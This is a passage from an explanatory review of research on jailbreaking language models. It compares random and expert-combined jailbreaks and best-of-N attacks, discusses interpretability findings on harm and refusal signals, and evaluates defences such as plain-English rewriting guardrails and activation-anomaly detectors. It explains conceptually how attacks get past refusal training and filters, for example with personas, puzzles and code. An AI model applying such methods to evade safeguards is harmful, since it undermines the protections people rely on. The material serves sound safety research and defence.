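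That protection includes more than safety training, because Timm and colleagues tested complete commercial services, which can run separate filters. When they sent the requests in plain form, Anthropic's service blocked every one before Claude Fable 5 generated anything. Google's service blocked at least 97% of the biological requests and xAI's at least 80%, but both blocked far fewer in the other areas. Random search also found no universal biological jailbreak for Google's or xAI's model, though it found some in each of the other four areas. Filters therefore probably explain part of these results, and a filter's success is weak evidence about how the model behind it generalises.

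Finding no jailbreaks in 1,500 attempts also doesn't mean that none exist. If 0.3% of the catalogue worked on a model, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss every working combination about 5% of the time. In a catalogue of 100 million, 0.3% is 300,000 jailbreaks. The test also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be more effective against well-protected systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that covers earlier models, Davies reported that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every system it tested, although some took hours.

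### Why the expert did better

The expert's combinations were 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert may have known of pairings that produce an effect neither technique has alone, or may have chosen individually effective techniques more often.

Timm and colleagues compared the two searches across ten cases, pairing each of the two weaker models with each of the five areas. They ranked the cases by average success rate, once for the random combinations and once for the expert ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.93, where 1 means identical order, so the expert did best where random search already did well. If the expert had discovered a different kind of weakness, some cases that resisted random search should have been easy for the expert, and the rankings would have differed more. Timm and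 colleagues concluded that the expert had amplified existing weaknesses rather than finding new ones.

The correlation is less informative about how the jailbreaks work. It shows that the same models and areas were weak in both searches, which would also happen if the strength of a company's filters determined both rankings. Both searches used the same 67 building blocks and spread their attempts evenly over the 23 carriers, so the expert had little chance of finding a completely new kind of attack. The sample is also small, with ten cases from two models.

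Timm and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing, for each building block, the random combinations that included it with those that didn't. The five blocks that the expert favoured most, relative to random search, all raised the average success rate. Five that the expert left out made almost no difference or lowered it. The expert also used proven blocks consistently across carriers. Much of the expert's advantage could therefore come from choosing blocks that usually help, whatever they are combined with.

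The way the researchers counted successes would magnify this advantage. A combination that succeeds on 76% of requests counts as universal, but one that succeeds on 70% is not counted at all. If many combinations are just below the cut-off, a modest improvement in each can greatly increase the count.

Timm and colleagues recommend that developers test combinations, because jailbreaks often work better when they use several techniques. This is sensible even if the techniques don't reinforce one another. But the study doesn't report how each complete attack compares with its techniques tried separately, so we can't tell how many combinations exceed the independence baseline.

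The random combinations could still provide a fairly direct test of the claim. Researchers could estimate the average effect of each building block, predict every combination's success from those effects, and check whether combinations of rarely paired blocks do better than predicted. With 1,000 combinations, they couldn't study each of the about 1,800 permitted pairs separately, but they could look for a trend across all of them. If the claim is right, the rarer the pairing, the more the combination's success should exceed the predicted level.

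### Many tries without a new ingredient

An attacker can also succeed by varying a prompt at random, without combining techniques at all. In this method, known as best-of-*N* jailbreaking, the attacker makes small random changes to a refused request, such as altering its capital letters, and sends each version until one works. If request *b* has a chance $p_b$ of succeeding on each try, the average success rate over *B* requests after *N* independent tries is

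$$\text{ASR}(N)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left[1-(1-p_b)^N\right]$$

A request with a 2% chance per try has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. But a 2% average across requests can be misleading, for the same reason that the independence formula can. It might mean that every request has a 2% chance per try, or that a tenth of them have a 20% chance and the rest have none. In the second case, at most 10% of requests would succeed, however many times the attacker tried.

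*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) studied this process in five small open models, mostly by adding random noise to the numbers that represent a prompt's words. For each harmful request, Biroli typically drew 100 patterns of noise and sampled 300 replies to each. Separate runs on two Qwen models used 10,000 patterns with one reply each. Biroli fitted a statistical model of how much requests differ in difficulty to the results from the first 100 patterns. It predicted, to within about 25%, the share of requests that would still fail after thousands more patterns.

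The noise produces jailbreaks without adding a role, code, a second language or any other concept to the request, so refusal can fail without an unusual combination of concepts. Such combinations might still be one effective way to make it fail, and noisy inputs are also unlike ordinary training data.

Some patterns of noise made a harmful answer much more likely than others did, so the random variation doesn't come only from sampling different replies. Biroli could predict much of this difference from the model's activations before it began to reply. A change to a prompt that means nothing to a person can therefore make a model more likely to answer. Adding a technique to a prompt also changes its wording, length and layout, so some of the apparent benefit of a combination could come from these incidental changes.

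The absolute success rates in this study are unreliable. One of its two automated judges flagged 4.4% of replies as unsafe, while the stricter one flagged 0.3%. In a human audit of one model's replies, 14% of those the first judge had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those the stricter judge had flagged. Repeated sampling makes such errors worse. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success in 100 tries, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Biroli repeated the main analysis with stricter labels and found the same general pattern, although all 10,000 tries then failed for up to 43 of the 400 requests.

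Repeated attempts could also explain why well-known jailbreaks look so strange. Suppose someone sends the quiz assistant 50 elaborate combinations and posts the one that works. Readers see the strange prompt that succeeded but not the 49 that failed. Fifty small variations on an ordinary prompt might also have produced a success. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of tries, which none of these combination studies did.

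Timm and colleagues came closest, sending each of their 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak. At least one of the ten attempts succeeded for 15 requests on Grok 4.5, one each on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and none on Claude Fable 5. Repetition alone therefore rarely worked, though ten identical attempts are a much weaker test than thousands of random variations. Luck can't explain the universal jailbreaks either, since each had to keep working on dozens of new requests.

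More recent models still fail occasionally, so attackers who keep trying may succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, the corresponding figures are 5.7% and 6.2%. If every attempt at a chemical request had the same independent 1.4% chance, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

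Gray Swan also ran a public contest that month in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to a range of models. About 2.8% of the messages succeeded, and the rate varied from 0.3% on the most resistant model to 11.4% on the least resistant. Only 1,179 people had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. If success were mostly repeated luck, nearly everyone who sent a few hundred messages should have succeeded at least once. Some participants may have sent very few messages, but the concentration suggests that the successful attackers found methods they could reuse.

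## What happens inside a model when a jailbreak succeeds?

Most successful jailbreaks look alike from the outside because the model gives an answer it should have withheld. The competing explanations differ on what happens inside the model before that answer, which researchers can check in open models by examining the activations.

### Three places where refusal can fail

Suppose that refusing a request takes three steps. The quiz assistant registers that the user wants something forbidden, this triggers a refusal signal, and the refusal signal outweighs whatever pushes the assistant towards answering. In the simplest model of this, the assistant refuses if

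$$w\,h>c$$

where *h* is the strength of the harm signal, *w* is how strongly harm triggers refusal, and *c* is the pressure to comply. For a plain request, let *h* and *w* both be 1 and let *c* be 0.5, so the assistant refuses.

A jailbreak could work by lowering *h* so that the assistant doesn't register the harm, as the representation version of the claim predicts. It could use a kind of input that safety training never connected with refusal, so that *w* is low, as the coverage version predicts. Or it could raise *c* until the pressure to comply outweighs the refusal signal, as the competing objectives explanation predicts.

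These matches are loose. A gap in coverage can also weaken the harm signal, as can a request that the model hasn't decoded yet or one that the user has reworded to contain less evidence of harm. Interference might weaken the refusal signal directly and leave the harm signal intact, which would look like a gap in coverage even though the cause was a misreading. An instruction to stay in character might also stop a refusal signal from forming, so a conflict between objectives could show up as a low *w*.

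Several small changes can together produce a jailbreak, even if no single step fails badly. If *h* and *w* each fall to 0.8 and *c* rises to 0.7, the assistant complies because the product of *h* and *w*, 0.64, is less than *c*. It would have refused after any one of those changes alone. Some combined techniques might work this way, in which case a researcher looking for a single broken step would find several small changes instead.

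### Separating harm from refusal

Researchers usually read these signals with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. They record the activations for requests they have labelled harmful or harmless, then fit a weight to each number in the activations. The probe adds up the weighted numbers and predicts harm if the total is high enough. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about harm, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also rely on something that often accompanies harm, such as the length of the request, as the detector in the cipher experiments seems to have done.

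Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal by changing the signal and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) did this with a direction they computed as the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The chat models they tested normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but removing this direction largely disabled refusal. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

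That result suggested that every jailbreak lowers the same signal, but later work has complicated this theory. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and of tasks the model can't do. Each kind had its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect. The researchers attribute this to a core of features that all the kinds share, plus others that are specific to one kind.

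The original direction also mixed harmfulness with refusal. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request and answers nearly every harmless one, the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of request could reflect harm, refusal or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting markers that chat software adds. At the first position, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, and at the second by whether the model was about to refuse.

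In a further test, researchers also asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing a harmless request's activations in the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them in the refusal direction generally left it at "No". So a model can move towards refusing a request without coming to treat it as harmful.

A reader of the researchers' forum post pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer, so the refusal direction may not have produced a real refusal in this test. The researchers replied that the direction may mostly encode the words a model uses to refuse, and that whether models have a more general concept of declining is an open question. The objection doesn't undermine the distinction between the two signals, but the "refusal signal" in these studies may be little more than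 a tendency to begin with "Sorry".

Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was low overall in jailbreaks, while the harm signal stayed strong for some types. They also found that retraining a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its harm signal. According to the review of the field in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026), Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that models still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that jailbreaks generally work by hiding the harm from the model.

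### Jailbreaks that fail at different steps

Some jailbreaks do seem to hide it, however. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B for three types of successful jailbreak. One gave the model a persona, one had another AI model repeatedly rewrite the request, and one hid the request in computer code:

| Jailbreak | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
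|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

With the persona, the model detected the harm but didn't begin to refuse. This could be a gap in coverage, but the role-play evidence suggests that the character's goals matter too. With computer code, the activations resembled those for harmless prompts. The representation version predicts this, but so does the simpler explanation that the model had not yet identified what the code was for.

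In the strangest case, the rewritten requests, the refusal signal was present without the harm signal, and the model still complied. Perhaps something other than the prompts' content triggered the refusal signal, and the pressure to comply outweighed it. This result contradicts the paper's own statement that successful attacks suppress the refusal signal before the reply begins.

Chua and colleagues also conclude that a model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it missed the harm in the prompt. This is not very surprising, because they found the harm direction for replies by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so a harmful reply should score high. The strong refusal signal during the reply is more interesting, because the model kept answering despite it. We would expect this if the pressure to continue a text outweighs refusal once an answer is under way. But Chua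 and colleagues plotted each type of jailbreak at the position where its signals peaked, so a brief signal may look stronger than it was over the whole reply.

In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a similar variety in older models. They tested seven jailbreak methods on five Llama and Vicuna models with up to 13 billion parameters. They trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless counterparts, such as a question about stealing personal information and one about protecting it, then applied the probes to jailbreaks at every layer. In Llama 2 7B, some methods that used nested fiction or recast the request as a different task looked safe in all layers. Others, including automated rewriting, looked safe in the early layers but harmful in the last ones.

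He et al. take the early readings as evidence that jailbreaks share a core mechanism, which is to deceive the model about harm. But prompts from most methods looked safe only in about the first ten layers, and the probes couldn't reliably detect plain harmful requests until around the tenth. The early "safe" readings are therefore weak evidence of deception. The late layers are more informative, and the methods differed there.

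The researchers also identified an attention head that promotes refusals and another that promotes compliant openings such as "Sure". They scaled each head's activity so that 1 is its normal level on the type of request it responds to. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Prompt | Compliance head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
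| Nested fiction | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Automated rewriting | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The nested fiction made both heads behave almost as they do for a harmless request. With automated rewriting, the refusal head was as active as for a plain harmful request, but the compliance head was active too. This is the clearest sign in these studies of a refusal signal forming and then being outweighed. He and colleagues summarise their results by saying that every method suppresses refusal, but their figures show no meaningful suppression with automated rewriting.

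In some cases, the model began by refusing and then answered anyway. The refusal signal was strong for the first few words and then faded. A study that looked only at the first word of the reply would have counted these jailbreaks as failures.

Across the five models, prompts that the probes rated as safer also tended to shift the two heads further towards compliance, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. Some of this agreement probably comes from the method, because He and colleagues identified the heads using words they had chosen with the probes' directions.

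### Does one mechanism explain every jailbreak?

If all jailbreaks worked the same way, a probe trained to recognise successful jailbreaks from some methods should also recognise those from others. Kirch, Field and Casper (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this on Google's Gemma 7B with 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made by applying 35 methods to 300 harmful requests. The median method succeeded 4% of the time, only nine exceeded 10%, and the best reached 83%.

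Kirch and colleagues trained probes to predict from the prompt's activations alone whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed. When the training and test data included the same methods, a linear probe was right 93% of the time and a nonlinear one 87%. They then tested probes on each of the nine most successful methods after training them only on the others. Average accuracy fell to 64% for the linear probes and 59% for the nonlinear ones, compared with 50% for guessing, and on some methods the probes did worse than guessing.

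A later version of the study, by Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, tested probes on five open models. The probes' accuracy on familiar jailbreak methods was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. On unseen methods, it typically averaged under 70% and was often below chance. The probes transferred consistently better only in a Mistral model that, according to the researchers, had received no safety training.

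This is evidence against a single shared mechanism. If every successful jailbreak lowered the same harm signal, for example, the probe could learn that signal from eight methods and use it to predict success on the ninth. Below-chance results are especially hard to explain with a shared mechanism, because they mean that a pattern associated with success for some methods was associated with failure for another.

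But a probe may score well on familiar methods by recognising which method was used, which would make the drop look larger than it is. Suppose one method succeeds on 80 requests out of 100 and another on 20. A probe that recognised only the method could predict "success" for the first and "failure" for the second, and be right 80% of the time without detecting anything about why jailbreaks work. On a new method that succeeds half the time, it would do no better than guessing. Different methods leave distinct traces in the activations, as Kirch and colleagues show, so a probe could easily learn this shortcut.

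Using the nonlinear probe to shift Gemma's activations also changed how often it answered harmful requests. Shifting them one way raised the share it answered from 17% to 74%, and shifting them the other way lowered it to 6%. So the probes found signals that affect compliance, but those signals didn't reliably predict which attempts would succeed with a new jailbreak method.

Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024). They measured how one type of jailbreak shifts a model's activations and found that reversing this shift also prevented other types from working. They took this as a sign that the different types share a mechanism. They also found that effective jailbreaks noticeably weakened the harm signal in most of the models they studied.

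The two results are compatible if jailbreaks produce a similar effect in different ways. Pushing a model back towards refusal should stop most jailbreaks, whether the harm signal was missing or something outweighed it. One intervention could therefore stop several types of jailbreak even if they had different causes.

Kumar and Ahuja avoid the problem by explaining one jailbreak at a time. They compare a successful jailbreak with the plain version of the same request, which the model refuses, and look for the smallest set of features that would restore the refusal if set to their values from the plain version. On a Llama chat model, six such changes were enough on average, while earlier methods often failed after 20. The changes that mattered most were in the words of the request in early layers, but almost all in punctuation and the formatting markers after the request in later layers. This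 agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm registers at the end of the request and refusal forms afterwards.

Restoring refusal with six changes doesn't prove that those six features caused the jailbreak, for the same reason that restoring it with a general push towards refusal doesn't prove a cause. But each change affects a particular feature at a particular word, so researchers can at least check whether that feature plausibly helps explain the jailbreak.

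### Safety features that stay silent

Sparse autoencoders can show more precisely which features a jailbreak weakens. Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that features for harmful concepts act first and influence the features that produce refusal. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) examined the 25 features its method ranked highest for countering jailbreaks. All 25 were weaker when a jailbreak surrounded the request, and only six were active at all. The researchers suggest that jailbreaks often suppress features that the plain request would activate and don't need to introduce new ones.

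A feature can be silent for two reasons. Perhaps nothing in the input activates it, or perhaps something does but other features hold it below its threshold. The second case closely resembles the way interference can hide a feature that is present. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, looked for it in five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but model what a layer computes, so that researchers can estimate how much one feature raises or lowers another. Their measure of the suppression on a feature *f* is

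$$\gamma_f=\sum_{s}\left|w_{s\to f}\right|\,\bar a_s$$

The sum covers the active features *s* that lower the activation of *f*. $\bar a_s$ is the average activation of *s* over the prompt, and $w_{s\to f}$ measures how far the direction that *s* adds to the activations lies along the direction that *f* reads. This weight plays the same role as the overlap in the readout formula.

Swain and Dutta first confirmed that refusal depended on the features they had chosen. Switching off a single feature turned as many as 82.5% of the tested refusals into compliance. They then had an automated method rewrite refused requests until they succeeded. Suppression of the most important features rose to between two and four times its earlier level, and their activation fell by up to 80%. Finally, they left the prompt unchanged and strengthened the suppressing features. The safety feature weakened and the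 model complied more often with related requests, but strengthening random features had no such effect.

This is the best evidence so far that something like interference contributes to jailbreaks in language models, but it doesn't establish the representation version, which requires a rare combination of features. Swain and Dutta suggest that story features may suppress safety features when a request is framed as fiction. A model might learn to do this because a villain's threats in a novel don't call for a refusal. In that case, the suppression would come from a very common combination. Swain and Dutta didn't measure how often the features occur together, so we can't tell from their results whether a common or a rare combination is responsible.

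Their measure probably also overstates the suppression. It uses averages over the whole prompt, so it includes features that attention may never bring together. It also leaves out features that push *f* up. A rewritten prompt could therefore raise the measure without making *f* less likely to activate. The fall in activation and the experiment with the strengthened features are stronger evidence.

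*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), a much smaller study, traced how features influenced one another in 30 jailbreak attempts on a Llama 2 chat model. Neither the suppression of safety features nor the appearance of new ones predicted which attempts succeeded. Success did correlate (0.46) with how much the prompt rerouted the paths of influence between features. But only four attempts succeeded, so a single different outcome could change any of these results considerably.

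### One jailbreak from beginning to end

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a single jailbreak. It traced the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model responded to a word puzzle whose solution was the name of a weapon. The prompt asked the model to solve the puzzle and explain how to make the thing the solution named. Claude wrote the word, gave a sentence of general information and then refused to continue.

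The trace showed that separate groups of features each contributed some of the letters, and nothing inside the model combined them into the concept before Claude wrote the word. Claude even misspelled the end of the word about a tenth of the time. It couldn't recognize the harm at this stage because it had not yet represented what the request was about. This is direct evidence that a model can start answering before it has decoded the request, a possibility that the cipher experiments left open.

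Claude still didn't refuse after it had written the word. Features for the weapon and for a request for instructions were both active, but they had not been combined into "instructions for making this weapon". The two features most relevant to refusal reached only about 10% and 30% of their level for a plain request. When the researchers activated a feature for the combined idea at that point, Claude could refuse immediately. Activating features for the weapon in general never made refusal the most likely outcome.

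The combined idea appeared only when Claude restated the request in its reply. By then Claude was partway through a sentence and was more likely to finish it than to break off. It refused at the start of the next sentence. The jailbreak therefore had two causes, because the model didn't detect the harm at first and the pressure to write a coherent sentence then delayed its refusal.

The middle stage is relevant to the claim about unusual combinations because Claude failed on a combination of two familiar things, the weapon and the request for instructions. But the trace suggests that attention didn't join the two features, whereas interference requires features to come together and distort one another. The pairing of the two ideas wasn't rare either, although it was unusual that one came from the prompt and the other from the model's own reply.

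Claude can refuse a dangerous combination when the request names both parts openly. The same paper describes a request for an advertisement recommending bleach and ammonia as a cleaning mixture. Claude will advertise either product alone but declines to advertise the two together, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. Lindsey and colleagues examined connections between features across many prompts and suggest that pretraining teaches a model about many specific kinds of harm, and later training connects these to a general feature for harmful requests, which triggers refusal. The coverage version depends on a mechanism like this, because the model could then know about a kind of harm but not refuse if later training never connected it to the general feature.

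These traces have serious limits. They cover a few prompts on one model, and the method doesn't show why attention didn't connect the features or why a feature that should have been active was inactive. A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) also shows that a single prompt can be misleading. The researchers spelled the word with spaces between its letters, expecting this to weaken refusal slightly. Claude refused more, and it even refused a harmless question about how to detect the weapon, which it had answered when the puzzle concealed the word. Testing only harmful requests would not have revealed that Claude was reacting to the spelling. The researchers suspect that the spaced spelling resembled jailbreaks from Claude's safety training, but they found no direct evidence of this.

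### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured how rare a prompt's combination of active features is, and no one appears to have tested whether that rarity predicts a jailbreak's success. The closest work is on ordinary mistakes. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the directions for two concepts overlap and used this to predict whether a model would fail when a task combined them. The method worked for invented commands, two-step reasoning questions and recalling facts in different languages. Models were reliable when the two directions were nearly at right angles and made more mistakes when they overlapped. This supports the idea that interference causes errors when concepts are combined, but the study didn't look at refusal, and it measured overlap rather than rarity.

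Like a direct test of interference, a test of rarity would need a model whose pretraining data researchers can inspect, but it would also need the model's safety training data. Researchers would run samples of each through the model and count how often every pair of features is active at the same position. They could then score the rarity of a new prompt *x* by averaging over the set $P_x$ of feature pairs that are active together in it:

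$$R(x)=-\frac{1}{|P_x|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_x}\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)$$

A high score means the prompt's features occur together less often than chance predicts. Researchers would have to calculate it from pretraining data to test the representation version and from safety training data to test the coverage version.

To test whether a pair of features is rare, the experiment should use fairly common features or a very large sample. If each feature is active at one position in a thousand, we would expect them to appear together by chance only once in a million positions, so finding no joint appearances would be very weak evidence that the pair is rare. If each is active at one position in a hundred, we would expect 100 by chance, and finding only one would be good evidence. The experiment would also need a small correction for pairs that never appear together, because their score would otherwise be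 infinite.

The researchers would then write matched sets of prompts. In one prompt, the user might ask the quiz assistant for the answers in a setting that pairs knitting with tax law, and in another, in a setting that pairs knitting with sewing. The two prompts should be equally long, give the same instructions and contain features that are equally common individually, so that the pressure to comply stays about the same. Each would have a harmless version in which the user asks when the quiz closes.

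The harmless prompts matter because an unusual setting could shift a probe's readings without affecting what the model recognises. Suppose the harm signal for the forbidden request falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in the rare setting. That looks like a failure to register harm, but it depends on what happens to the permitted request:

| Harm signal | Common setting | Rare setting, if the model loses track of the harm | Rare setting, if every reading shifts |
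|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden request | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Permitted request | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Difference | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If every reading falls by 0.4, the activations still separate the harmful and harmless requests as well as before. Only a smaller difference between their readings shows that the model has lost information about the harm. Responses to the harmless prompts would also show whether the assistant understands the rare setting and whether it refuses anything that looks odd.

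If the representation version is right, both the difference and refusals of the forbidden request should decrease as pairs become rarer in pretraining. If the coverage version is right, the difference could stay large while refusals decrease for pairs that are rare in safety training, even if those pairs are common in pretraining. If competing objectives are responsible, a pair's rarity in pretraining or safety training should not matter much as long as the instructions stay the same.

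Researchers could then raise the harm signal in the rare setting to its level in the common one and see whether refusal returns. They would have to stop at that level, because raising the signal too far makes a model refuse harmless requests too. If refusal returned only for the forbidden request, the jailbreak probably worked because the signal was weak. If refusal didn't return, the failure must occur later in the model's processing.

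Even this experiment would depend on the quality of the features. A sparse autoencoder is trained on ordinary text, so it may represent the most unusual prompts least accurately and could miss the combinations that matter. Researchers would need to measure how accurately it reconstructs the model's activations for each prompt, and compare rare and common settings only where that accuracy is equal.

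## Do defences against unfamiliar inputs work?

Until someone runs such an experiment, defences are the next best test of whether putting a request in a familiar form restores refusal and whether wider training protects a model. Their failures can also be informative, for instance when they block harmless requests that just look odd.

### Rewriting the request in plain English

Broomfield and colleagues built a guardrail that rewrites the input before the protected model sees it. A language model turns the input, including any images, into a plain English instruction that states what the user wants, without answering it. The protected model then responds to that instruction. If it refuses, the user receives the refusal. Otherwise the guardrail discards the rewritten version and the model answers the original input. For example, the quiz assistant might rewrite a picture puzzle as "give me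 the answers to the quiz" and refuse that instruction without responding to the puzzle.

Broomfield and colleagues used GPT-4o both to rewrite requests and to answer them. They tested the guardrail on the two attacks that had worked best against GPT-4o, which both spread a request over several images. For comparison, they also tested NeMo Guardrails, a widely used system from Nvidia:

| System | Harmful requests that got through | Harmless requests refused |
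|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with the rewriting guardrail | 6% | 17% |
| Verdict on the rewritten request only | 14% | 6% |

The last row is the most informative, because judging the rewritten requests let through fewer harmful ones than GPT-4o did alone and also blocked fewer harmless ones. A system that had only become more suspicious would have let through fewer harmful requests but blocked more harmless ones, as NeMo did. The full guardrail refuses more harmless requests than GPT-4o alone only because it passes the original request to GPT-4o, which can still refuse it. However, the harmless set was small, with 90 requests in each of two forms, so four percentage points is about seven refusals.

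These results support the coverage version, since GPT-4o could read the pictures well enough to write the requests out, and it refused those requests in plain English after answering them as pictures. But the representation version is still possible, because writing a request out gives a model another chance to recognise that it is harmful. Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised the dangerous idea in its word puzzle only after restating it, and GPT-4o may likewise have missed the harm when it answered the pictures directly.

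Rewriting a request in plain English also removes the need to decode it and any surrounding instructions, so the other explanations could account for part of the improvement. A useful control would rewrite each request as a different set of pictures. If that restored refusal nearly as well as plain English did, the attacks must have depended on incidental details, and familiarity would not be the reason the guardrail works.

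The rewriting model must understand the input at least as well as the model it protects, so Broomfield and colleagues recommend one that is at least as capable. It also receives the attacker's text, so an attacker who knows about the guardrail can try to mislead the rewriting model. The test did not cover this case, because its attacks were designed for GPT-4o without the guardrail.

### Measuring distance from ordinary activations

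Another approach checks whether the model's activations look normal, without changing the request. Such a detector learns from prompts that contain no jailbreaks, so it might catch new methods. By contrast, the probes that Kirch and colleagues trained on known jailbreaks often failed on new ones.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, start with 800 harmless prompts and 800 plainly harmful ones. They store the activations that each prompt produces at every layer. When a new prompt arrives, the detector ranks all 1,600 stored prompts at each layer by how close their activations are to the new ones. It then averages the ranks of the ten closest harmless prompts:

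$$r_\ell=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\mathrm{rank}_\ell(b_i)$$

Here $b_i$ is the *i*-th closest harmless prompt at layer ℓ. If the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, they rank 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If twenty harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one, the ten closest harmless prompts rank 21 to 30 and the average is 25.5. A model with 32 layers gives a list of 32 averages. A standard anomaly detector, fitted only to the lists for harmless prompts, then scores how unusual the new list is.

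Zhang and colleagues tested this on ten jailbreak methods and four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, all now old. On average, a randomly chosen jailbreak had about a 94% chance of scoring as more unusual than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Their detector did best of the eight compared in 31 of the 40 pairings of model and jailbreak method.

The detector didn't learn from any jailbreaks, but the researchers used some of the ten methods to compare settings, such as the number of stored prompts. Some of the stored harmful prompts also came from the same collection as the requests inside the test jailbreaks, which could have made those jailbreaks easier to detect. When the researchers drew the stored prompts from other combinations of sources, the average fell to 88%. One combination without that collection still reached 93%, so the overlap probably isn't the main reason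 the method works.

The detector may be responding to harmfulness rather than strangeness. In the example that Zhang and colleagues plot, jailbreaks lay closest to plainly harmful prompts in the middle layers and moved towards harmless ones from about layer 22. An input that was merely odd would have no particular reason to resemble harmful prompts. The pattern suggests that the middle layers represented something about the harm and that later layers lost or overrode it, which a simple misreading of the input would not easily explain.

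Even when attackers knew how the detector worked, it caught 76% of their attempts on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. Each of four earlier detectors caught at most 28% of the attempts designed to evade it.

Other recent detectors provide weaker evidence about new forms. FrameShield, from *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), learns how harmless prompts are usually framed and flags prompts that deviate. It stayed accurate on jailbreaks with goals left out of its calibration, but this tests how it handles new subjects rather than the new forms that the claim about jailbreaks concerns.

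*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) tests a defence that bypasses the layers where it detects signs of a jailbreak. The defence stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. The signs were small, local changes in otherwise normal activations, so even a successful jailbreak needn't make the activations very abnormal. Attacks that spread their influence over many layers could escape the defence.

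### Harmless requests that look odd

Zhang and colleagues paid more attention to false alarms than most. In one test, they set their detector to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, and it caught 95% of jailbreaks. It flagged only 2% of innocent questions that contain alarming words, such as how to make a bomb-shaped cake. However, a quarter of the detector's stored harmless prompts were questions of this type from the same benchmark.

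Harmless prompts can also resemble jailbreaks without using alarming words. One of the ten methods translates requests into Zulu, so the obvious comparison is an innocent request in Zulu, but the harmless test prompts came from ordinary chats and the benchmark of alarming questions. The choice of harmless prompts can change a detector's results considerably. In *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), a method that tracks changes in a model's uncertainty separated harmful from harmless prompts much less well when the harmless ones came from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Harmful prompts were associated with falling uncertainty in the Llama and Qwen models and rising uncertainty in Gemma, so they did not look abnormal in the same way in every model.

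Even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble when attacks are rare. If a share *r* of requests are jailbreaks, and a detector catches a share *t* of those and flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, the share of its alarms that are genuine is

$$\frac{r\,t}{r\,t+(1-r)\,f}$$

Half of the prompts in Zhang and colleagues' test sets were jailbreaks. At that rate, a detector with *t* = 95% and *f* = 5% is right in 95% of its alarms. Now suppose that one request in a thousand is a jailbreak and one in twenty is harmless but unusual, because it is in verse, in mixed languages or in a data format. The detector might then produce these results on 100,000 requests:

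| Type of request | Number | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Harmless, unusual form | 5,000 | 50% | 2,500 |
| Harmless, ordinary form | 94,900 | 2.6% | about 2,470 |

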